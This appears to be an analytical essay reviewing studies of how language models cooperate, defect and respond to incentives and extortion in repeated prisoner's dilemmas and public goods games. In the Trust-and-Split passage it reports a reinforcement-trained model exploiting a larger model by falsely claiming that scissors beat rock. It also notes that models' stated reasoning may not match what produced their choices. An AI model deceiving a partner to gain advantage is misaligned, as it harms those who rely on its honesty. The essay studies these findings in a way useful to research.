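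Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) also varied the termination probability in *Strategic intelligence in large language models*, which Pal and colleagues summarise. They entered older models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in tournaments against ten classic strategies, and successful players became more common from one tournament to the next. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, Claude reciprocated but forgave, and OpenAI's models cooperated more than the others. Gemini was similarly willing to defect later, when Pal and colleagues shortened the game. These descriptions are based on averages over games in which the models saw up to 20 rounds of history, so they show how each model played against a particular mix of opponents, not necessarily fixed strategies.

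### Repeating Dal Bó's experiment with models

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's comparison of uncertain and fixed-length games with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the matching fixed lengths were one, two and four rounds. People had cooperated at these rates:

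| Expected or exact number of rounds | Uncertain end | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, mutual cooperation in every round is an equilibrium in only one of the six treatments, the one with a continuation probability of 0.75. People partly followed this pattern, cooperating most in that treatment.

The models also cooperated more when they might meet the same partner again, but Zheng and colleagues conclude that they applied such rules more rigidly than people and adjusted less to changes in the game. The human averages appear to combine both of Dal Bó's sets of payoffs, while the payoffs given for the models come only from the first, so the direction of the response is more informative than small differences between people and models, which don't mean much.

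The same researchers tested how well models adapt to predictable opponents by having them play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. People beat both programs, while the models beat one and lost to the other by an average of about six rounds. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost to it by twenty. Evidently, a model that can calculate an equilibrium won't necessarily detect its opponent's pattern. It needs to do so in a repeated dilemma, because the best response depends on how the partner plays.

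### What cooperation costs

Pal and colleagues varied the stakes by changing x, the number of points a player gained in the current round by defecting, whatever the partner did. Each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator, and x for mutual defection. By the grim-trigger formula, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least x/10.

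The models were told only that the game would last "several rounds". When x is 1, that is easily long enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. When x is 9, mutual cooperation earns only 1 point a round more than mutual defection, and cooperation is an equilibrium only if the game's expected length is at least ten rounds. When x is 10, cooperating gains nothing, since every outcome gives the two players 20 points between them. The table shows how many of 50 opening moves were cooperative.

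| | x = 1 | x = 5 | x = 9 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini | 46 | 40 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 8 |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shortest expected game in which cooperation is an equilibrium | 1.1 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | None |

Gemini was the only model whose opening move changed with the cost while the game was still a dilemma. GPT-5 again changed mostly in forgiveness, returning to cooperation after mutual defection in 49 trials when x was 1 and in 24 when x was 9.

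The results for an x of 10 are the strongest evidence against the idea that these models weigh up payoffs. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation every time, although it risked 10 points and could not increase what the two players earned together. After its partner had exploited it, Llama still cooperated in 47 of 50 trials, more often than it did for most smaller values of x. A player pursuing its own total would not give away points like this, though one who wanted to be kind might. It seems more likely that the models responded to the familiar form of a prisoner's dilemma without working out whether cooperation was worthwhile in this one.

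Features unrelated to payoffs can also change how models play. Huynh and colleagues (2025), whose work Pal and colleagues review, found that the strategies models used in ten-round games depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese.

### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play actual games against one another and against copies of themselves, with the full history in each prompt. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it specified exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game it played, while the other models never defected.

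GPT-5 earned 32 points against each of the other models, the maximum possible against tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Against a copy of itself it earned 28, and it could have earned 30 by defecting a round earlier. Backward induction implies defecting in every round, which none of the models did, but GPT-5 did defect in the last round, where defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. The evidence is limited because each pairing played only one game.

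Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the tenth round, which is odd because both had defected in all 50 single-round trials. They could evidently find the dominant move in a single round, but didn't play it in the same situation at the end of a longer game. One explanation is that they failed to connect the two situations, perhaps because they had to answer with a single letter. That can't fully explain the result, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, also cooperated to the end. Another explanation is that the models tend not to defect against a partner who has cooperated in all nine previous rounds, as one would expect of a player following a cooperative norm. An experiment could compare the two explanations by asking the models, just before the last round, which move would earn more.

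### What the prompt asks for

In further trials, Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the baseline prompt. Some of these sentences encouraged competition and others encouraged generosity. The table gives the closest known strategy for each one.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
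| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

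Constant defection is a sound choice for a model told to get more points than its partner, because a player who always defects can never finish behind, though both players may end up with very few points.

Telling a model to maximise its own points is different because it adds almost nothing to the baseline prompt, which already defined the reward as total points. Yet this instruction turned Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o from cooperators into near-constant defectors. It also lowered scores in the tournament that Pal and colleagues calculated from these strategies, with w at 0.01. The three defectors averaged about 1.4 points a round, GPT-5 1.5 and Llama 1.8, whereas all five had averaged at least 2.9 without the instruction.

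Two of the five strategies in that group were still conditionally cooperative, far more than enough to make opening with cooperation worthwhile in a game expected to last a hundred rounds. Constant defection would have been right only if the models had good reason to expect nearly everyone else to always defect. They seem to have treated "maximize your own" as an instruction to be selfish in each round. This myopic play is easy to mistake for rational self-interest because the prompt asked for self-interest.

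The instruction doesn't always have this effect. Tewolde and colleagues also told GPT-4o to maximise its points, and it still averaged 1.75 on their scale from 1 to 2 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their prompt, they referred to total points, reminded the model that its partner would see its moves, and asked it to think step by step. Any of these could account for the difference, and they would be easy to test one at a time.

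### Selection and stated reasons

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people kept switching to whichever model scored best. They started with equal shares of the six models and, at each of 1,000 steps, increased the share of those earning more. The models themselves didn't change. In repeated games, the average payoff rose from 0.587 to 0.992, which is almost full cooperation. In single-round games, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

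So selection for individual payoff removed cooperation in games where defecting earned more and strengthened it in games where cooperating earned more. This is good evidence that, among these models, defecting in the repeated games usually earned less than cooperating. It is weaker evidence that any particular model understood this, because a population can reach a sensible outcome just by losing its worst players. The result also depends on the starting mix of models. With more unconditional cooperators, models that exploit them would have done better.

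Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, leaving out the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning. Across the games, the most common justifications were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. When the same partners met repeatedly, influencing the partner and deciding whether to trust it were also common. Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini sometimes mentioned reciprocity. Conforming to a social norm, avoiding unequal outcomes and beating the other player hardly ever came up.

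This is weak evidence that newer models cooperate because it pays. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so other justifications would have been surprising. A person given the same instruction might also leave out their moral reasons. The written reasoning also may not match what produced the choice. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as dominant and then chose at random, giving unpredictability as its reason.

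### Which models respond, and to what

Nearly all the models play differently depending on whether a game is repeated, but only some respond to finer changes in the incentives. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested responded as follows.

| | One round instead of several | Higher stopping probability | Higher cost of cooperating | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects | No change | No change in opening move | Cooperates |
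| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly defects | Cooperates less | Cooperates less | Cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Defects | No clear trend | Forgives less | Cooperates |
| GPT-5 | Defects | Forgives less | Forgives less | Defects |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cooperates | No change | No clear trend | Cooperates |

GPT-5 comes closest to responding to all four incentives, and it hardly ever defects first in a repeated game unless it knows that the round is the last. Gemini responds most to the stopping probability and the cost but misses the easiest gain, which is in the tenth round. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested clearly distinguish one-round games from repeated ones. It is still unclear whether they take proper account of δ, because the repeated games never included a value low enough to rule out steady cooperation.

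These results support the view that models defect in single-round games to maximise their payoff. They give much less support to that explanation when models defect from the start of a long game. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, models did this mainly when a sentence in the prompt called for selfishness or competition, and it was usually the wrong choice for a model trying to maximise its own total. The newest models in either experiment date from late 2025, so models released since the middle of 2026 may respond differently.

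## Defection that loses points, and cooperation that invites exploitation

When we know the partner's strategy, we can usually test a single defection by counting how many points it lost compared with the best response. Programmed partners make this easy, and they also put every model in the same position, which is one reason Affonso included them in his experiments.

### A calculation that stops after one round

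*SODE* quotes the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, in round 3 of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The model let p stand for the chance that its partner would cooperate. Cooperating would then earn 3p on average, and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Since 4p + 1 is greater than 3p for any p, it chose to defect. In another trace, from round 14, it used the game so far to estimate p at about 0.5, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, and defected.

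This is correct for a single round. The error is to treat p as fixed when the partner's next move may depend on what the model does now. Let q₁ be the chance that the partner cooperates next round if the model cooperates now, and q₂ the chance if the model defects. Defecting gains 1 + p points immediately. If the model plans to cooperate next round, defecting now loses it 3(q₁ − q₂) points in that round, and perhaps more later. The model's argument holds in every round if q₁ and q₂ are equal, as they are for a partner who flips a coin.

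They differed widely in this experiment. Qwen3-8B played against four programmed partners, two extortionate and two generous, originally designed for a study of human players, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). Each partner cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the previous round. The last three columns of the table follow from those probabilities, and the final column gives the net loss in points from defecting once, well before the end of the game, and then returning to cooperation.

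| Partner | Cooperates after the player cooperated | Cooperates after the player defected | Always cooperating earns, per round | Always defecting earns, per round | Points lost by one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortioner | 54–69% | 0% | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Mild extortioner | 79–86% | 0% | 2.54 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Mildly generous | 100% | 8–15% | 3.00 | 1.57 | 0.77 |
| Strongly generous | 100% | 18–36% | 3.00 | 2.23 | 0.45 |

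In a 30-round game, the best response to all four partners is to cooperate for 29 rounds and defect in the last. Against the strong extortioner, this earns about 57 points on average, while constant defection earns 30. Against the strongly generous partner, it earns 92, while constant defection earns about 69.

The model couldn't have known these probabilities at the start. By round 14, however, it had a record of every move so far, and it could have counted the partner's cooperation separately after its own cooperative moves and after its own defections. Pooling the two into a single estimate of 0.5 threw away the information it needed. (A model that has defected from the start has nothing to count in the first group, and has to try cooperating to find out.)

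### How the five models behaved

The direct test in *SODE* used five open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompt stated that the game would last exactly 30 rounds, that the partner would stay the same, and that the goal was to maximise the model's own total score. It labelled the choices C and D and didn't describe the partner's strategy. Each model played 50 games against each of the four partners.

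There were two main measures. Discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The drop after betrayal is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which only the partner defected.

| Model | Type | Discrimination | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
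| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Neither measure tracks points, although *SODE* treats high scores as a sign of healthy reciprocity and scores near zero as a failure to adapt. A player who made the best response to all four partners would cooperate in 29 of 30 rounds with each and score about zero on both measures, the same as a player who always defected. Olmo's score of 0.02 is therefore very weak evidence of how well it played.

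The same problem affects the finding that instruction-tuned models show "passive compliance". Llama cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Against these particular extortioners, cooperating after a betrayal is the higher-scoring choice, even though it looks like weakness. Llama's behavior probably wasn't based on this calculation, since it also cooperated less with generous partners than with extortionate ones, which makes no sense as a way to score points.

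None of the four partners always defects. One that did would be a better test of harmful compliance, because each act of cooperation would lose exactly 1 point and gain nothing.

*SODE* also contains single-round games, where comparing 4p + 1 with 3p is correct. When the models knew nothing about the other player and nobody would learn of their choice, the reasoning models still cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20 per cent. The trials included only ten such cases, so the figures are rough. Even so, they fit badly with the paper's description of reasoning models as hyper-rational, since these models often ignored the one-round argument in single-round games, though they used it in repeated games, where it was wrong.

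The results also do not carry over to language models in general. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which language models played against 240 classical strategies and did as well as the best of them, and sometimes better. The models cooperated first, retaliated when provoked, forgave, and adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy mid-game.

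### One added sentence

In a further test, the prompt began with a reminder that the strategy with the highest immediate payoff may not produce the highest total score. Qwen's discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its drop after betrayal barely changed (0.93 to 0.91). Llama's scores stayed negative. One summary table in *SODE* makes the effect look larger because it compares Qwen's 0.80 with 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models without the reminder. Qwen was the only reasoning model given the reminder in this test.

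The prompt had already specified 30 rounds and asked for the highest total, so the one-sentence reminder added no facts about the game. Its large effect on Qwen's play suggests that the model could take later rounds into account but often didn't unless prompted. However, the game has only two moves, so a warning against the one with the higher immediate payoff comes close to recommending the other.

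With the reminder, Qwen cooperated more with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without it. This counts against mere obedience, which should have raised cooperation with everyone. It doesn't establish foresight either, because a model that had worked out the consequences would have cooperated with the extortioners too. My best guess is that the reminder had a simpler effect, pushing Qwen to open with cooperation and then respond in kind. Cooperation of that sort lasts with a partner who cooperates first and breaks down with one who opens by defecting.

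Researchers could add the same reminder to games where defection is correct, such as a single round or a match against a partner that moves at random. A model that was thinking ahead again would still defect there, while one that was taking the reminder as a hint to cooperate would cooperate more. They could also replace the reminder with a neutral question about how the partner's next move will depend on the model's own.

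### What an extortioner can enforce

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a straight-line relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. Strategies with this power are called zero-determinant, after a step in the proof. An extortionate one guarantees that

extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1),

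where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. For the strong extortioner in the table, χ is 3, so it gains three points above that baseline for every one that its partner gains.

To find what a constant cooperator earns, let x be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. The cooperator averages 3x and the extortioner averages 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x. Putting both averages into the equation gives 4 − 2x = 3(3x − 1), so x is 7/11.

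| Partner's behaviour | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Flips a coin each round | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The partner can choose a point on this line but can't leave it. *SODE* describes the reasoning models' mutual defection with extortioners as a coordination failure, and describes the instruction-tuned models as vulnerable to exploitation because they score lower than the extortioner. A model playing against a fixed extortioner can avoid one of these criticisms only by becoming more open to the other.

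By refusing to cooperate, the partner loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73. The partner's loss shrinks as the extortioner demands more. With an extortion factor of 10, a constant cooperator averages only 1.31 points a round, so a partner that always defects loses less than a third of a point per round. Because this is still a loss, a model instructed to maximise its total score needs some other reason to refuse.

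### Why people refuse

People often give up money by refusing to cooperate with an extortioner. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds for money, each against one of the four programs. The students knew only that there would be many rounds, and nobody told them that their opponent was a computer. They cooperated 34 per cent of the time with extortioners and 68 per cent with generous partners. Cooperation with generous partners rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten, but cooperation with extortioners did not rise significantly.

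On the measure that *SODE* uses, these people would have scored about 0.34, almost the same as DeepSeek's 0.33. Qwen already scored above the human figure before the reminder, and the reminder moved it further away. The comparison is rough because the people played twice as many rounds and didn't know when the game would end.

Students who held back cooperation from the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round for each 10 per cent reduction, while the extortioner lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret holding back as costly punishment. They argue that slow learning alone can't explain it, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

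Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found conditions in which people stop refusing to cooperate with an extortioner. They tested the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program on 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether students knew they faced a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, they cooperated with the extortioner 68 per cent of the time, about as often as with the generous program, and they cooperated more as the game went on. Neither knowing about the computer nor playing more rounds had this effect alone. So people seem to need time to discover that cooperating raises their score, and they also resist an unfair share more when they think a person is taking it.

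Fairness could justify refusal for a player who cares about equal outcomes, but the prompt in *SODE* asked for points. Refusal could also be justified as deterrence. Suppose a player in a 30-round match refuses for ten rounds and loses about 9 points against the strong extortioner. If the partner then cooperates fully, the player gains 1.09 points a round for the remaining twenty, or about 22 in total. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance of this is above roughly 42 per cent. The chance was zero in *SODE* because the programs couldn't change their strategy, but the prompt didn't reveal that. A model might therefore have had a reasonable case for refusing even though refusal lost points. However, the traces that *SODE* quotes contain no reasoning about how the partner might respond.

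Evidence on whether refusal deters human extortioners is mixed. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that attempts at extortion succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise destroyed cooperation. Losing that cooperation gives a would-be extortioner a reason to stop. But in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, where players could earn a €10 bonus for competitive success, partners often retaliated and the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Punishment of this size is unlikely to deter someone who has a reason outside the game to finish ahead.

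### GPT-4 after one defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 for T, R, P and S. The prompt gave the number of rounds and the points for each outcome, but the basic version didn't set a goal or describe the partner. One programmed partner defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. Against this partner, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the remaining nine.

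GPT-4 was right not to forgive that partner. It earned nothing in round 1 and 10 points in each later round, for a total of 90, while returning to full cooperation would have earned 72. Not forgiving would be a mistake if the partner played tit-for-tat after its opening defection. The next table compares GPT-4's play with a more forgiving plan of cooperating in round 2, copying the partner in rounds 3 to 9, and defecting in round 10.

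| Partner after defecting in round 1 | GPT-4's play | Forgiving plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 90 | 74 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 50 | 74 |
| Always defects | 45 | 40 |

In round 2, GPT-4 couldn't tell which of these partners it had. Forgiving is better once the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat exceeds about 17 per cent if the only alternative is a partner who always defects, or 40 per cent if it is one who always cooperates. GPT-4's defection in round 2 could have served as a test, because a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated in round 3. The actual partner didn't, so by then GPT-4 had good evidence for continuing to defect.

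But GPT-4 probably wasn't reasoning this way. When its partner cooperated in every round, GPT-4 did too, including the last, and scored 80, although constant defection would have scored 100. Grim trigger would also have cooperated throughout, and GPT-4's success against the partner who defected once owed much to luck. When the prompt revealed that this partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, so it could exploit a cooperative partner whose plans it knew.

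Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish. They accept that its continued defection is equilibrium play in a game of known length, and object mainly that it lowers the pair's joint score. "Unforgiving" is fair, but "selfish" is harder to reconcile with the 20 points GPT-4 gave up against the unconditional cooperator. GPT-4 still refused to forgive when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the cover story or the length of the game, or added an explicit goal. It returned to cooperation in round 3 when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. That is sensible if the information is true, because a partner who defected by accident is more likely to reciprocate.

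### Partners that learn

A player that best-responds to fixed partners can be exploited by partners that adapt their strategies to it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks in games of 100 rounds. They trained an agent against many different simple strategies until it could identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which would accept a poor share when that was the best it could get. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

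Unconditional trust is even easier to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then submit their proposals simultaneously. They average 50 points each if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, but only 27.5 if both demand everything.

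Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximise its own reward. Its opponent was a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps the small model began to take the larger share, and the gap then widened. It did this partly by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The result held on average over three training runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

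They then repeated the experiment with a different frozen partner, trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning based on how well the agent has done in recent rounds. If the agent has done well, training also strengthens actions that benefit the other player, and if it has done badly, training weakens them. The resulting agent rewards good treatment and punishes bad treatment. Over eight runs, a new learner trained against this agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned more.

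In Trust-and-Split, agents that had learned to maximise the two players' combined reward averaged only 17.5 points against greedy agents, who averaged 50.6. The reciprocating agents limited greedy opponents to 30.0 and earned 26.2 themselves, close to the 27.5 that greedy agents get against each other. With copies of themselves, they averaged 41.6. They weren't entirely fair to the unconditional cooperators, taking somewhat more than half. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents instead of reciprocating ones, and the method also failed when Piche and colleagues tried it on an Olmo model without adjusting the settings.

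Without the term added by Advantage Alignment, training in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma ended in constant defection. Several open models started above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it as each copy learned to maximise its own reward. Each agent was then making a best response to the other, but they earned 1 point a round, while agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96.

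## Public goods experiments: defection that pays one agent and costs the group

Two players who always defect may each be making a best response and still earn a third of what they could have had. Public goods experiments make this loss easy to see because researchers usually report the group's total earnings. A low total shows that the group wasted points, but whether any one member could have earned more by contributing depends on how the others would have reacted.

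### When contributing can be a best response

In a linear public goods game, each point a player contributes gives m points to each of the n players, including the contributor. This marginal return m is the multiplication factor divided by n. The game is a dilemma when m is below 1 but nm is above 1. A contributor then loses 1 − m on each point, while the group gains nm − 1. In a single round, each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, but the group's total is highest when everyone contributes everything.

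Now let the game continue with probability δ, and suppose everyone plays a group version of grim trigger, contributing fully until anybody holds back and never again after that. If a full contribution counts as 1, steady contribution earns nm a round. A player who holds back earns 1 + (n − 1)m at once and 1 in every later round. Contributing is at least as good when

nm/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + (n − 1)m + δ/(1 − δ),

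which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m).

With four players and an m of 0.4, the threshold is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, the same as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Adding players while m stays fixed lowers the threshold, because a defector has more contributions from others to lose. If the multiplication factor stays fixed, m shrinks as the group grows and the threshold rises. With a factor of 1.6, the threshold is 0.25 for two players, 0.5 for four and 0.56 for seven.

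Opening with a contribution is harder to justify in a group than in a pair, because one free-rider is enough to make the conditional contributors stop contributing. With four players, an m of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9, it risks 0.5 and gains 8.5 if all three partners are conditional contributors, so it is worthwhile when the chance of that is at least one in eighteen. If each partner is independently either a conditional contributor or a constant free-rider, the share of conditional contributors has to be at least 38 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the two-player dilemma with the same δ.

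### Four pairs of models in six games

Li and Shirado compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each, and every point contributed returns half a point to each player. Each player contributes all 100 points or none, and the prompt sets no goal.

The study also used two other cooperation games, the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give a partner who has none. Three more games measured punishment. In second-party punishment, a player whose partner has failed to return a gift can give up 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the player can do the same to someone who has taken points from a third person. In the ultimatum game, the player states the lowest offer it would accept, knowing that a refusal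 leaves both sides with nothing. Each model played each game 100 times. The arrows in the table point from the model without reasoning to the model with reasoning.

| Pair | Points given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Punished, second party | Punished, third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
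| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | Lower | Higher |

The partner makes no choice in the dictator game, so better prediction of the partner can't explain why a model gives less. All four reasoning models gave less anyway, which suggests a difference in what they pursue and not just in how well they calculate. They were still far from maximising their points, which would have meant giving nothing.

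In the single-round dilemmas, free-riding maximizes an agent's own payoff, so by that standard most of the reasoning models played better. The pattern varied across the pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning (later models that answer directly also defect in single rounds), and extended thinking barely changed Claude's behavior. The punishment results were also mixed, since R1 demanded 22 points in the ultimatum game where V3 accepted 10, while o1 accepted slightly less than GPT-4o.

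Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in writing before answering. Five or six steps of reasoning cut its contribution rate by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33 per cent. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58 per cent.

Both manipulations have flaws. In one example that Li and Shirado describe, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to "ensure self-interest", a goal that nobody had given it. In the reflection test, the initial answer was cooperative 96 times in 100, so asking the model to reconsider could hardly change the rate except by lowering it. A useful control would ask a model that usually defects to reflect in the same way. If it then cooperated more, reflection would be working mainly as a prompt for the model to change its answer.

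### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

To test the repeated game, Li and Shirado formed groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 and ran each mix 100 times, with ten rounds each time. Groups of four GPT-4o players nearly always contributed, while groups of four o1 players contributed about 20 per cent of the time throughout. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. The contribution rate in groups with two of each began at about 57 per cent and ended below 50.

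The all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the all-o1 groups 740. These figures seem to measure how much more a group earned than it would have by keeping its points, a gain that can't exceed 4,000. If so, each member of an all-GPT-4o group finished with about 1,980 points and each member of an all-o1 group with about 1,185, including the points they received each round. That is still a large loss for the o1 groups, but it means GPT-4o members finished with about 1.7 times as many points, rather than 5 times as many.

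Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. That follows from the rules, because every member receives the same share of the pool and whoever contributes less keeps more. A free-rider therefore earns more than the contributors in its group even if its strategy is bad. To find out whether free-riding increased o1's earnings, we have to compare them with what a contributor in its place would have earned.

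If all four players contribute, each gets 200 points a round. A lone free-rider gets 100 plus 50 for each other player who contributes, so it earns more than 200 only if, on average, more than two of the other three keep contributing. GPT-4o's contributions fell when it played with o1, and fell faster when the group had more than one o1. Li and Shirado conclude that the loss of cooperation eventually lowers earnings even for individuals. The most direct test would compare the earnings of a single o1 among three GPT-4o players with those of a GPT-4o player in an all-GPT-4o group.

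### Was o1 short-sighted?

Free-riding in round 1 is no evidence that the reasoning models were short-sighted, although Li and Shirado describe them as trapped in individual rationality and unable to take account of the wider outcome. At that point the models knew only that future interaction was uncertain, not that the game would repeat. The threshold for sustaining cooperation in this game is a δ of one third, and a player could reasonably expect a lower δ or doubt that all three strangers were conditional contributors.

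From round 2 on, however, the prompt includes the previous result and a statement that the model "will play the game again with the same group". A player who began by treating every stopping probability as equally likely would put the chance of another round at two in three in round 2 and ten in eleven by round 10. Expecting a short game is therefore a weak justification for defecting after the first round.

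The partners' behaviour may be a better justification for o1's free-riding. A contribution loses the contributor 50 points, and each extra contribution it draws from another player in a later round returns 50. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if it leads the other three players to make more than one extra contribution in total over the rest of the game. It is unclear whether this was true in an all-o1 group, where the others contributed a fifth of the time. Li and Shirado could check this from their records by counting how often o1 contributed after rounds with none, one, two or three other contributors. If o1 hardly reacted to its partners, free-riding was the best response in an all-o1 group, and the charge of short-sightedness is wrong for later rounds as well.

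### Free-riding with a choice of institutions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient. The other group had no sanctions, and its members kept the extra 20 tokens.

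The prompt gave the current round number but not the total, and set no goal. Agents saw anonymous records of everyone's actions, with new labels each round, so they couldn't reward or avoid a particular partner across rounds. For seven players in one group, the grim-trigger threshold of 0.56 corresponds to an expected length of only 2.3 rounds, so a short horizon again does little to justify free-riding.

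In the table, "free-riding" means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The column for earnings without punishment is calculated from the contributions. If nobody contributes or punishes, each agent gets 40 tokens a round, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but every punishment token destroys 4.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding | Earnings without punishment | Actual earnings |
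|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 47.5 | 37.0 |
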